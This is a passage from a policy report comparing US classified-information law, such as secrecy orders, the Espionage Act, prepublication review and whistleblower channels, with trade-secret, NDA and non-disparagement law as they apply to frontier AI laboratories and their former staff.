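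The policy had these costs, but it seems to have kept the technology out of public view. Words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945, when the orders ended. This is fairly good evidence that the orders limited publication, although classification was also holding back information at the time, and it does not show what spies obtained.

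It is hard to know how much of this applies today. Secrecy orders are far rarer now than during the war, so they probably have little effect on the direction of research across the economy. But an order that lasts ten years could do more damage to a small company with one product and no government customer than the wartime orders did, since most of those ended within five years.

### Private nuclear work

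An inventor can normally avoid a secrecy order by never applying for a patent. In the nuclear field, however, the born-secret doctrine applies to private work whether or not anyone files. The best-known example is SILEX, a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium that the Department of Energy classified under the Atomic Energy Act in 2001.

The Federation of American Scientists at first called SILEX the only case of its kind, then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's Office of Classification, knew offhand of at least one more, which involved a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of enriching uranium with lasers. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also treated as classified some of the laser fusion work done by KMS Fusion, a private company. Both accounts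 are recollections, and the correction gives few details. SILEX was the first determination under the 1998 rules, which came long after the KMS Fusion case.

The correction also describes how the government found such work. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to report as soon as a process had been demonstrated, so that the commission could advise on classification. Weston-Dawkes spoke of "a long history" of officials approaching people in the private sector whose work needed review.

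### AI methods that nobody patents

The Invention Secrecy Act has no equivalent of the 1972 notice. The company in the earlier example cuts its training costs by a third by presenting the data in a certain order. If it keeps the method as a trade secret and files no patent application at home or abroad, the Patent Office has nothing to screen or place under a secrecy order. The company has good reason not to file, since it could hardly check whether rivals were using the method in their own data centres.

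If the company did apply for a patent, the Act could cover the method. Computers were a heading on the 1971 list and on a heavily redacted one from 2009, though an agency would still have to find that disclosure would harm national security. The order would stop the company from publishing the method or explaining it to new engineers without a permit, but probably not from using it. Gross notes that firms under secrecy orders could still profit from using their inventions internally, as an AI company would when training a model. Customers could use the finished model without learning the order of its training data. A secrecy order might therefore harm an AI company much less than it harmed a chemical company whose product revealed the invention to anyone who bought it.

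An order would also do little to stop other researchers who found the same method from publishing it. The criminal penalty applies only to people who know of the order, so a company that had made the discovery independently and had never heard of the order could publish it without committing that offence.

Even a company that wants a patent may publish before it applies. American patent law allows inventors to file up to a year after their own disclosure. Nestor argues that Congress weakened the Act by widening this allowance in changes that took effect in 2013. If researchers post a paper in January and their employer files in June, a secrecy order in July cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

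The government has considered broadening patent secrecy. In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the Patent Office asked for comments on secrecy orders to protect "economic security", meaning the ability of American firms to get the full benefit of their research. Such a rule could cover many more AI patents than one limited to national security. But companies and lawyers' groups objected that it would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system, and some officials who ran the wartime program had voiced a similar fear in 1945. The objection is strong for methods that companies can easily hide, since a broader power would give them more reason not to file.

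To reach unpatented methods, Congress would have to require researchers to report them, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did, and officials would need a way to find those who didn't. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines that problem for a possible international halt to advanced AI development. It cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip, to develop. Scher knows of no method for reliably finding every computer cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory usually has to test them on far more chips before relying on them. Inspectors would be more likely to notice those tests, but by then the researchers would already know the method.

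## Prosecution, lawsuits and dismissal

Under American law, an inventor who wilfully breaks a secrecy order risks two years in prison, and penalties for disclosing other government secrets range from a $12,500 fine to death. A company whose trade secret gets out usually sues for money. This division between criminal law for state secrets and civil law for trade secrets is only partial. Stealing a trade secret can be a federal crime, and most people with security clearances who mishandle secrets never go to court but lose their access and often their jobs.

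### The Espionage Act

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, before the modern classification system existed, so most of it protects information "relating to the national defense" rather than classified information. Quist quotes the Supreme Court's description of national defense as "a generic concept of broad connotations", which covers the armed forces and preparations for war. A classification stamp helps prosecutors show that a document qualifies, but the defendant can argue that the government had already released the information.

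Each offence in Section 793 carries up to ten years in prison. The first two cover gathering information, for instance by entering a naval base or copying a blueprint. They require "intent or reason to believe" that the information will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, according to LSU Law's *Espionage Act*. Prosecutors mostly charge leakers under later subsections, which make it a crime to wilfully give defence information to someone not entitled to it, or to keep it from the official who is. The government must show that the leaker had reason to expect harm if he or she passed on information only by word of mouth, but not if the leaker handed over a document. A note to the section in GovInfo's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* gives prosecutors ten years to bring charges, twice the usual federal limit.

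Section 794 punishes people who pass defence information to a foreign government. Counsel Stack's *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government* shows that it has the same wording on intent. The maximum sentence, however, is life imprisonment, or death in a few situations, such as when the information directly concerns nuclear weapons. The narrower Section 798 covers classified information about codes and the interception of communications. It expressly forbids publishing this information and carries up to ten years in prison.

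None of these sections has a public-interest defence. Suppose the engineer who measured the new radar's detection distance gives a newspaper a Secret report showing that the radar misses most small drones and that its makers hid the problem. The jury would have to decide whether the report related to national defence, whether the reporter was entitled to receive it and whether the engineer acted wilfully. The public's need to know about the fault would not be a legal ground for acquittal, and the judge would probably exclude evidence of that need. In 2012 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that a good motive was irrelevant to the Espionage Act charges against John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had talked to journalists. Motive can still affect the sentence.

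The main argument for this rule is that a defence of good intentions would encourage each of the millions of people with clearances to decide which secrets deserve protection. Prosecutors might also have to reveal more secrets to prove that a leak did harm. An objection to the rule is that it is not in itself a defence to prove that officials classified information to conceal violations of law, which they are forbidden to do. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that, under section 798, it does not matter whether the government classified the information properly. Congress could address much of this objection by creating a defence only for people who leak evidence of illegality, which would not protect every well-meaning leaker.

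### Disclosing Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act bases its penalties mainly on intent. A person who communicates Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2274*. Someone who did not intend this but had reason to believe it would happen faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Both apply to anyone, including a private citizen such as Morland.

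A third offence applies mainly to insiders, including current and former government employees, members of the armed forces and contractors' staff. They commit it by disclosing data when they know or have reason to know that it is Restricted Data and that the listener is not authorized to receive it, even if they expect no harm. FindLaw's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* lists the maximum penalty as a fine of $12,500, with no prison term. The maximum fine was $2,500 until 1999, according to Justia's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* (2016).

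A warhead designer who boasts to a friend could still face a heavier penalty than the Atomic Energy Act's, because the Act leaves other criminal laws in force. Prosecutors could charge the designer under section 793 for the same conversation and seek ten years in prison if they could show that the designer had reason to expect harm. The Act's maximum penalty for either communicating Restricted Data or tampering with it is life in prison. Congress removed the death penalty from the tampering section in 1969, according to GovInfo. But a person who gives nuclear weapons information to a foreign state could still be sentenced to death under section 794.

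### Losing a clearance

Prosecutors must prove guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, but an agency can withdraw a clearance if it concludes that keeping it would not be clearly consistent with national security. Official guidelines require the agency to resolve doubts against the employee. The employee normally gets written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal within the executive branch. Outside review is limited because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny one.

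A weapons designer who loses a clearance may have to leave the field, since almost every employer in it requires one. Agencies can also reprimand staff, suspend them without pay or dismiss them. Officials can impose these sanctions for carelessness that prosecutors ignore, and can do so without explaining the secret in open court. The 815 violations at contractors in fiscal 2025 far outnumber the people the Justice Department charges under the Espionage Act in a typical year.

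A private employer can dismiss someone for breaking an NDA just as quickly, and usually without asking a judge. The person can then look for work with a competitor, whereas losing a clearance still affects someone who changes employers.

### What a company can win in court

Before 2016, the owner of a trade secret sued mostly under state law. That year, the Defend Trade Secrets Act added a federal claim. If the paint company's chemist takes its formula to a rival, the company can sue both the chemist and the rival, and it has to prove only that its claims are more likely true than not.

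A judge can issue an injunction that forbids the chemist and the rival to use or disclose the formula. The judge cannot stop the chemist from taking the new job, and may restrict the work there only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the chemist knows. The company can also recover its losses, plus any profits the rival made that are not already counted in those losses. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge may add up to twice that amount and the company's legal fees.

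In extraordinary cases, a judge can send federal officers to seize property, such as a laptop containing the formula, before the other side knows about the lawsuit. The company must show that an ordinary order would fail because the chemist would hide or destroy the material. It must also put up money in case the seizure proves to be a mistake, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. Judges have rarely granted such seizures.

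Independent discovery, reverse engineering and the owner's failure to protect the secret are all defences. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that OpenAI had copied a user's "frameworks" for AI. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that the user had developed them in OpenAI's public tool, and so had shared them with a company that owed her no duty of confidence.

American trade-secret law has no general public-interest defence either, although it gives immunity for some confidential reports of suspected crimes. European law protects disclosure more broadly. Kilic notes that the European Union's 2016 directive makes exceptions for whistleblowing and for protecting other legitimate interests.

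### When stealing a trade secret is a crime

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes. One is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, punishable for an individual by up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The other is ordinary trade-secret theft, punishable by up to ten years in prison. For ordinary theft, prosecutors must show that the thief meant someone other than the owner to profit from the secret, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

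This requirement separates thieves from leakers more clearly than the Espionage Act does. If the chemist gives the paint formula to a newspaper because one of the ingredients is poisonous, the company may have a good claim for breach of contract, but prosecutors would struggle to show that the chemist wanted anyone to make money. A radar engineer who leaked for equally good reasons could not make that argument under section 793.

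| Offence or claim | Who can bring the case | Burden of proof | Maximum penalty | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 years per count | Not defence information, or not wilful; no public-interest defence |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | Life, or death in some cases | No intent or reason to expect harm to the US or advantage to a foreign nation |
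| Espionage Act, section 798 | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 years | Not classified, or outside the listed subjects; no public-interest defence |
| Restricted Data, intent to harm | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | Life and $100,000 | No such intent |
| Restricted Data, reason to expect harm | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 years and $50,000 | No reason to expect harm |
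| Restricted Data, insider disclosure | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | $12,500 | No reason to know the data's status or the listener's |
| Economic espionage for a foreign state | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | 15 years and $5 million for an individual | Not a trade secret, or no intended or known foreign benefit |
| Theft of a trade secret | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 years; for a company, $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | Not a trade secret, or no intent that another should profit |
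| Defend Trade Secrets Act | The secret's owner | More likely than not | Injunction and up to triple damages | Independent discovery, reverse engineering, poor protection |
| Breach of an NDA | The other party to the contract | More likely than not | Damages or injunction | Information outside the contract, or an unenforceable term |
| Loss of clearance | The agency | Doubts count against the holder | Loss of access and often of employment | A reply and an appeal within the executive branch |

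### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

The same theft can lead to both a lawsuit and a prosecution. In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files from a company server. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber agreed to buy in August 2016 for about $680 million in stock. After Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, a supplier accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Waymo thought the board resembled its own design for lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and sued Uber in February 2017.

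Levandowski was not a defendant, but he refused to testify because his answers might incriminate him. The threat of prosecution therefore made the civil case harder to prove. Judge William Alsup still found enough evidence by May to order Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from lidar work. He also referred the matter to federal prosecutors, and Uber fired Levandowski later that month. The companies settled on the fifth day of the trial, in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information, though Uber's chief executive said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company.

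Prosecutors charged Levandowski in August 2019 with 33 counts under the Economic Espionage Act. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document that tracked the project's progress, and prosecutors dropped the rest. Judge Alsup sentenced him in August 2020 to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Google about $757,000. Alsup let him delay prison because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any time. Google had also won $179 million from him in a separate arbitration over his departure, and he had filed for bankruptcy.

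Waymo obtained an injunction within three months of suing, but Levandowski was not indicted until two and a half years after the suit began. Uber paid to settle the lawsuit, and prosecutors never charged the company. Levandowski faced prison only in the criminal case. Because the lawsuit was settled and Levandowski pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets.

### When a trial would expose the secret

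A government that prosecutes a leaker may have to reveal more than the leaker did, because criminal trials are public and the jury has to understand why the information mattered. The US government declassified some Restricted Data in 1951 to prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had helped pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and again in 1964 to try George John Gessner for disclosing atomic information, as Quist recounts.

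Some defendants take advantage of this through graymail, which means threatening to reveal secrets at trial so that prosecutors will drop the charges. Others need the secret evidence for their defence. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to deal with both. Before trial, defendants must tell the government which classified information they expect to use, and the judge decides whether it is relevant and admissible, in a closed hearing if the government asks for one. The government can then offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the fact that a document would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If the judge rejects it, the Attorney General may still forbid disclosure, but the judge can then dismiss some or all of the charges.

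The 1980 law lets the government find out in advance what a prosecution would expose, but it does not let the government convict people while withholding evidence they need. Quist cites the case of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, which involved secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. Prosecutors dropped some of the charges against him because the documents they needed were classified. In 1989 a judge dismissed the entire case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, after the Attorney General refused to release information for his defence. In 2009 prosecutors abandoned an Espionage Act case against two pro-Israel lobbyists, partly because a trial would have disclosed classified information.

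In civil cases the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when three civilians died in the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret equipment. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it even from the trial judge, provided that the head of the department had personally considered the matter and formally claimed the privilege. The report, which the Air Force declassified in the 1990s, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. This is a good reason for judges to read such documents themselves. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005.

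The privilege can end a lawsuit if one side cannot make its case without the secret evidence, and the government does not have to give up anything in return. It affects companies too. When the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft, the contractors argued that the Navy had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that no court could decide that argument without exposing secrets, and it left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit.

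A company that sues over a trade secret has a milder version of the same problem, because it must describe the secret in enough detail for the defendant to answer. In suits under California's trade-secret statute, the owner must do this before it can demand the defendant's documents about the secret. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not set the same deadline, but the owner must still identify the secret eventually. Judges can seal court papers, restrict them to outside lawyers and experts, and close the courtroom for part of a trial, as Alsup did in Waymo's case. The owner must still decide which claims it can prove, and Waymo, which started with a list of 121 alleged secrets, went to trial on eight.

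### Lawsuits between AI companies

Plaintiffs filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024 and the most since the 2016 Act took effect, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. AI companies have strong reasons to sue because they compete fiercely for engineers and AI has relatively little other intellectual property protection, according to lawyers quoted in Schliep's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (2026). California also voids contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so trade-secret law is one of the few ways companies there can respond when employees do.

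Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired its staff and encouraged them to steal source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. She also refused to give xAI six months to look for evidence.

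By June xAI's case had narrowed to one event. It alleged that Xuechen Li, a former engineer, had disclosed methods for training its Grok 4 model in a recruiting presentation to OpenAI. Lin dismissed the suit again, this time without permission to amend it, for the two reasons that Mondaq explains:

1. xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew or should have known that it was hearing trade secrets. A slide marked "confidential" might have referred to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment process private.
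2. Even if Li disclosed secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. The law requires a company to acquire secrets actively, disclose them or use them.

xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, as Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, reported, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees. The newest ruling, on September 30, went against OpenAI. The judge refused the fees because xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious", according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, which uses xAI's newer name.

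Lin ruled only on xAI's allegations, so her decisions do not establish whether OpenAI learned anything useful. Any evidence that OpenAI used the training methods would probably be in OpenAI's files, which xAI could not search before its complaint survived a motion to dismiss. Federal agents investigating a theft can ask a judge for a search warrant before anyone files charges, but they need probable cause.

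Apple has made more progress against OpenAI, in a suit over hardware rather than AI models. Its July 2026 complaint alleges that a former engineer used a security flaw to download dozens of files after leaving Apple, and that OpenAI's hardware chief told job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. On October 14 Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The promise, which Davila can enforce, also requires OpenAI to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence. By the end of November Apple had listed at least 481 alleged secrets, and OpenAI had countersued with its own claims of theft, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481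 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*.

A case that Apple itself won may help OpenAI. In 2020 a California appeals court held that a company does not steal a trade secret merely by hiring someone who knows it, as Mondaq points out. Under that rule, training methods that engineers remember are harder to protect than files, because a download usually leaves a record that the owner can show a judge.

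## What former insiders may publish

The US government requires people to promise lifelong secrecy before it gives them access to classified information. It also requires many former insiders to submit their writing to officials before publishing it, a process called prepublication review. Companies ask for promises of secrecy too, but they mostly enforce them by suing after a disclosure, and employment law limits what they can demand.

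### Promises that last for life

Everyone with access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, a general nondisclosure agreement, according to FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Signers promise never to reveal classified information to anyone without verifying that the recipient is authorized. They also sign over to the government any royalties they earn by breaking the promise. The form doesn't require them to submit everything they write for review, but if they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask.

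A second, stricter form, 4414, applies to people with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. They must submit for review any writing, including fiction, that contains SCI, describes the activities that produce it, or might be derived from it.

Agencies add their own rules. In *Edgar v. Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021) described those of the CIA; the Defense Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications; and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies.

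| Agency | What former staff must submit | Time allowed for review |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on subjects where the author had classified access | 30 days as a general rule, longer for long or complex works |
| Defense Department | Official information on military matters, national security or "subjects of significant concern" | Authors should submit articles 10 working days ahead and books 30 |
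| NSA | Anything that might contain information not approved for release | 25 days as a goal |
| ODNI | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

Suppose a former CIA analyst writes a book about satellite surveillance. She sends the manuscript to the CIA, whose reviewers look for classified information and may refer chapters to the NSA or the Defense Department if they involve those agencies' secrets. The CIA then sends her a list of passages to cut. She can offer to reword them or appeal within the agency, and if that fails she can sue. Referrals often take the most time, because each agency has its own queue and none of the time limits is binding.

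### Marchetti and Snepp

The courts approved prepublication review in a case against Victor Marchetti, who had been executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director before he resigned in 1969. He published a novel about an invented intelligence agency, criticised the CIA in a magazine and sent publishers an article that the government said contained classified information. In April 1972 the government asked a court to make him submit his writing for review before publishing it.

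Judge Haynsworth (1972), in *United States v. Marchetti*, upheld the secrecy agreement Marchetti signed on joining the CIA, but only for classified information that was not already public. Marchetti kept his right to criticise the CIA like any other citizen. Haynsworth refused to enforce the oath Marchetti signed on resigning where it covered unclassified information. He also gave the CIA at most 30 days to respond to material Marchetti submitted for approval.

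An author who disagreed with the CIA could go to court, but under Haynsworth's opinion the judge could ask only whether the information was classified and whether someone had already disclosed it, not whether it deserved to be classified. Haynsworth thought judges knew too little about intelligence to see why an apparently trivial fact might matter. His colleague James Craven agreed with the result but wanted judges to be able to overturn a classification that was plainly arbitrary.

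The CIA first ordered 339 deletions from the book Marchetti then wrote with a co-author, but reduced them to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The agency could therefore accept publication of about half the passages it had wanted removed. The book came out in 1974 with blank spaces where text was missing.

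Frank Snepp had served with the CIA in South Vietnam. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, an account of the agency's conduct there, without submitting it for review, though he had led officials to believe that he would. The government sued. Marchetti's case had concerned secrets that he might reveal, but in Snepp's the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

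In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had to give up everything he earned from a book he had published without the agency's review. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. The justices reasoned that he had held a position of trust and had violated that trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained, because an author working alone may not recognise which details would expose a source. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, had testified that some foreign sources had stopped working with the agency because of Snepp's book and others like it.

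The majority chose this remedy, known as a constructive trust, because the alternatives seemed weak. Nobody could put a figure on the harm. A jury might have awarded punitive damages, but the government might have had to reveal secrets to prove its case. Taking the earnings required no such proof, and an author who went through review would not risk losing them.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the CIA would have had to clear the book as written, so Snepp's earnings came from his own legitimate work and not from the breach. Stevens also doubted Turner's evidence, since the trial judge had not let Snepp's lawyers ask whether any particular source had left because of the book. The government itself had told the Supreme Court that punitive damages would be sufficient. The majority nevertheless decided the case without full briefs or oral argument.

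Stevens is more persuasive about the earnings, but the majority was right that review would mean little if authors could skip it and then defend themselves by showing they had guessed correctly. A fixed fine for failing to submit could have met both concerns, though Congress would have had to create it.

The two cases leave some doubt about who must go to court when an author and an agency disagree. In *Marchetti*, Haynsworth put that burden on the author. The majority in *Snepp* wrote in a footnote, citing *Marchetti*, that the agency would have had to seek an injunction. In practice, a cautious author who wants to publish a disputed passage has to sue and wait.

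### The challenge to the whole system

In 2019 five former employees sued the four agencies and asked the courts to strike down prepublication review. Their lawyers at the ACLU (2020), a civil liberties organisation, argued that the rules on what to submit and what to cut were vague and too broad and lacked safeguards against abuse.

Terms such as "subjects of significant concern" leave authors unsure what they cover. One of the five, Timothy Edgar, who had worked at ODNI, said the requirement had dissuaded him from writing some pieces. The historian Richard Immerman, also formerly of ODNI, submitted a history of the CIA in January 2013 and waited until July for an answer. He appealed and eventually published about 80 percent of what the reviewers had cut. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, usually got his books back within two months, but the agency took eleven to review *Whistleblower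 at the CIA*. He believed all its changes were meant to spare it embarrassment.

The challengers also alleged that some former officials got faster and more sympathetic reviews. The best-known dispute about political influence came a year later, over a memoir by President Trump's former national security adviser John Bolton. The career official who reviewed it concluded in April 2020 that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then reviewed it again, and the government sued to stop publication. A judge refused to block the book because copies were already in circulation, though he thought Bolton had probably put secrets at risk. The government dropped the case in 2021. The dispute shows that political appointees can intervene in a review, but a single prominent memoir can't show how reviewers treat ordinary authors.

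Niemeyer and two other judges rejected the challenge in June 2021. They accepted that the rules discouraged people from writing, which gave the five the right to sue. But the five had challenged the whole system rather than a decision about a particular book, so showing that the system sometimes worked badly was not enough. The five had also signed agreements accepting review.

Niemeyer responded to the vagueness objection by comparing the review process to a funnel, in which authors submit a lot because they might reveal a secret by accident, and reviewers remove only a little. On delay, he noted that the agencies had target times and that a few slow reviews of books did not make the policy unconstitutional. The challengers had also objected that reviewers cut facts already in the newspapers, and he answered that a former official who repeats such a fact may confirm it.

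His answer on arbitrary cuts is less convincing. He wrote that most of the categories are "binary", since information either is classified or is not. That is true once an official has decided. But the CIA's agreement also covers information that an author knows is awaiting a decision, and the executive order gives officials a good deal of discretion in deciding. Immerman's experience suggests that reviewers can be wrong about much of what they cut, although the judges dismissed the case before anyone tested Immerman's account. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

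### What a company can ask of people who leave

A chemist who resigns from a paint company must protect the company's formula for as long as it remains a trade secret, so the duty ends if a rival publishes the formula. Contractual duties to protect other confidential information often last for a fixed number of years. A former official's duty to protect classified information continues even after a leak.

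A paint company cannot claim everything a former chemist learned on the job. In his dissent in *Snepp*, Justice Stevens quoted a 1916 British decision that lets workers use the skill and knowledge they acquire in a job, but not their employer's secrets. The chemist may apply a general understanding of how paints dry. It is less clear whether the chemist may use a memory of which fifty mixtures failed, because that memory is both experience and valuable information.

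A non-compete clause avoids the problem by keeping the chemist away from rivals for a period. Courts in most states enforce such clauses only if they protect a legitimate interest and last no longer than necessary. Stevens thought the courts should have tested Snepp's promise the same way, and noted that most private agreements with no limit of time or scope would fail. The majority answered that law designed to preserve competition had no bearing on the CIA.

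California bans non-compete clauses, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. The ban applies to the many frontier laboratories based there. A 2024 federal rule would have banned most non-competes nationwide, but a court in Texas blocked it, and the Federal Trade Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it reveals nothing confidential. Companies often ask for one in return for severance pay. The First Amendment would prevent the CIA from imposing such a term on Marchetti, but it restricts only the government. A private employer can therefore pay former employees not to criticize it, subject to laws that protect particular statements, such as reports of crimes or harassment.

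### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used this freedom aggressively until 2024. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. According to a passage of her article quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, those who refused could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

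Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his apology. But Vox obtained documents that executives had signed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed a separation letter that required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units, according to a passage that Hasnain quotes on a personal website. Kwon admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

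Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was on some of the documents that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, and that some employees had only a week to decide. A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause. OpenAI may also never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units or enforce the non-disparagement terms, and that it would remove those terms from its standard exit papers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher who had refused to sign, helped organise an open letter in June that asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. He accused OpenAI of recklessness, but his one specific example was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then acknowledged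 that it had run a limited test before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that confidentiality agreements may explain why he and others offered so little detail.

The next complaint concerned what employees could tell the government. On July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's confidentiality agreements had broken its rule against stopping people from reporting to it. Their letter referred to a formal complaint already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024) reported that the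 SEC would not say whether a complaint existed. The SEC rarely announces investigations that it closes without charges, so the public may never learn what came of the complaint.

Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees had asked its permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. The second question matters because employees who must ask permission reveal to their employer that they are thinking of reporting it.

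Laboratories do not routinely publish the agreements their staff sign, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the agreements require in 2026. OpenAI's 2024 promise covered criticism and equity, but did not release anyone from ordinary confidentiality. Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, but the law does not give those staff a right to publish.

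### A weapons designer and an AI researcher

A retired weapons designer who thinks the government has tested the safety of an ageing warhead too little may publish that opinion, but not the Restricted Data that would prove it. If she submits her article for review, the reviewers might take months and cut the measurements that make it persuasive. They cannot lawfully cut the criticism, and once they clear the text, she can publish it without fear of punishment.

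The Department of Energy asked the physicist Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, to cut about a tenth of his memoir. Ford thought the material was harmless and long public, so he made only minor changes and published the book in 2015. The government took no public action against him. His case suggests that officials sometimes take no action when disputed passages are published, but a designer with more recent knowledge would be unwise to count on that.

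A researcher who has left a frontier laboratory and thinks it rushed the tests of a dangerous model can publish immediately, without official review. However, he has to judge for himself whether the test results are confidential, and only the company can give him a reliable answer. The company has a commercial reason to refuse, no deadline for replying and no duty to hear an appeal. A lawyer can advise him but cannot promise that the company will not sue.

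If a former AI researcher has signed a non-disparagement agreement, even publishing his opinion may breach the contract. He could also have more to lose than Snepp, who gave up his book's earnings but kept his CIA salary. Under the terms that OpenAI withdrew in 2024, a researcher could have lost equity earned over years of work for a single critical post. Without such terms, he is freer than a former weapons designer to criticise his former employer and may use any facts that are already public. He may still be unable to publish the test results that would show whether he is right.

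## Whistleblowers under each system

An insider who cannot lawfully publish a warning may still be able to report it confidentially to an official who can investigate. American law provides channels for this in both secret programs and companies, and bars employers from punishing some of the people who use them. Whether an insider can safely report a danger depends on who employs them and, often, on whether it involves a violation of the law.

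### Reporting inside a classified program

Suppose a CIA engineer discovers that her managers have hidden a guidance fault that could make a secret surveillance drone crash into a town. She can take the matter to the agency's inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and illegality and reports to both Congress and the agency's director. The inspector general's staff hold clearances, so she can show them the test results.

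If she wants Congress to know, she can use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It covers any "urgent concern", which includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The hidden fault would probably qualify even if it broke no law, but an objection to drone surveillance in general would not. The complaint then goes through these steps:

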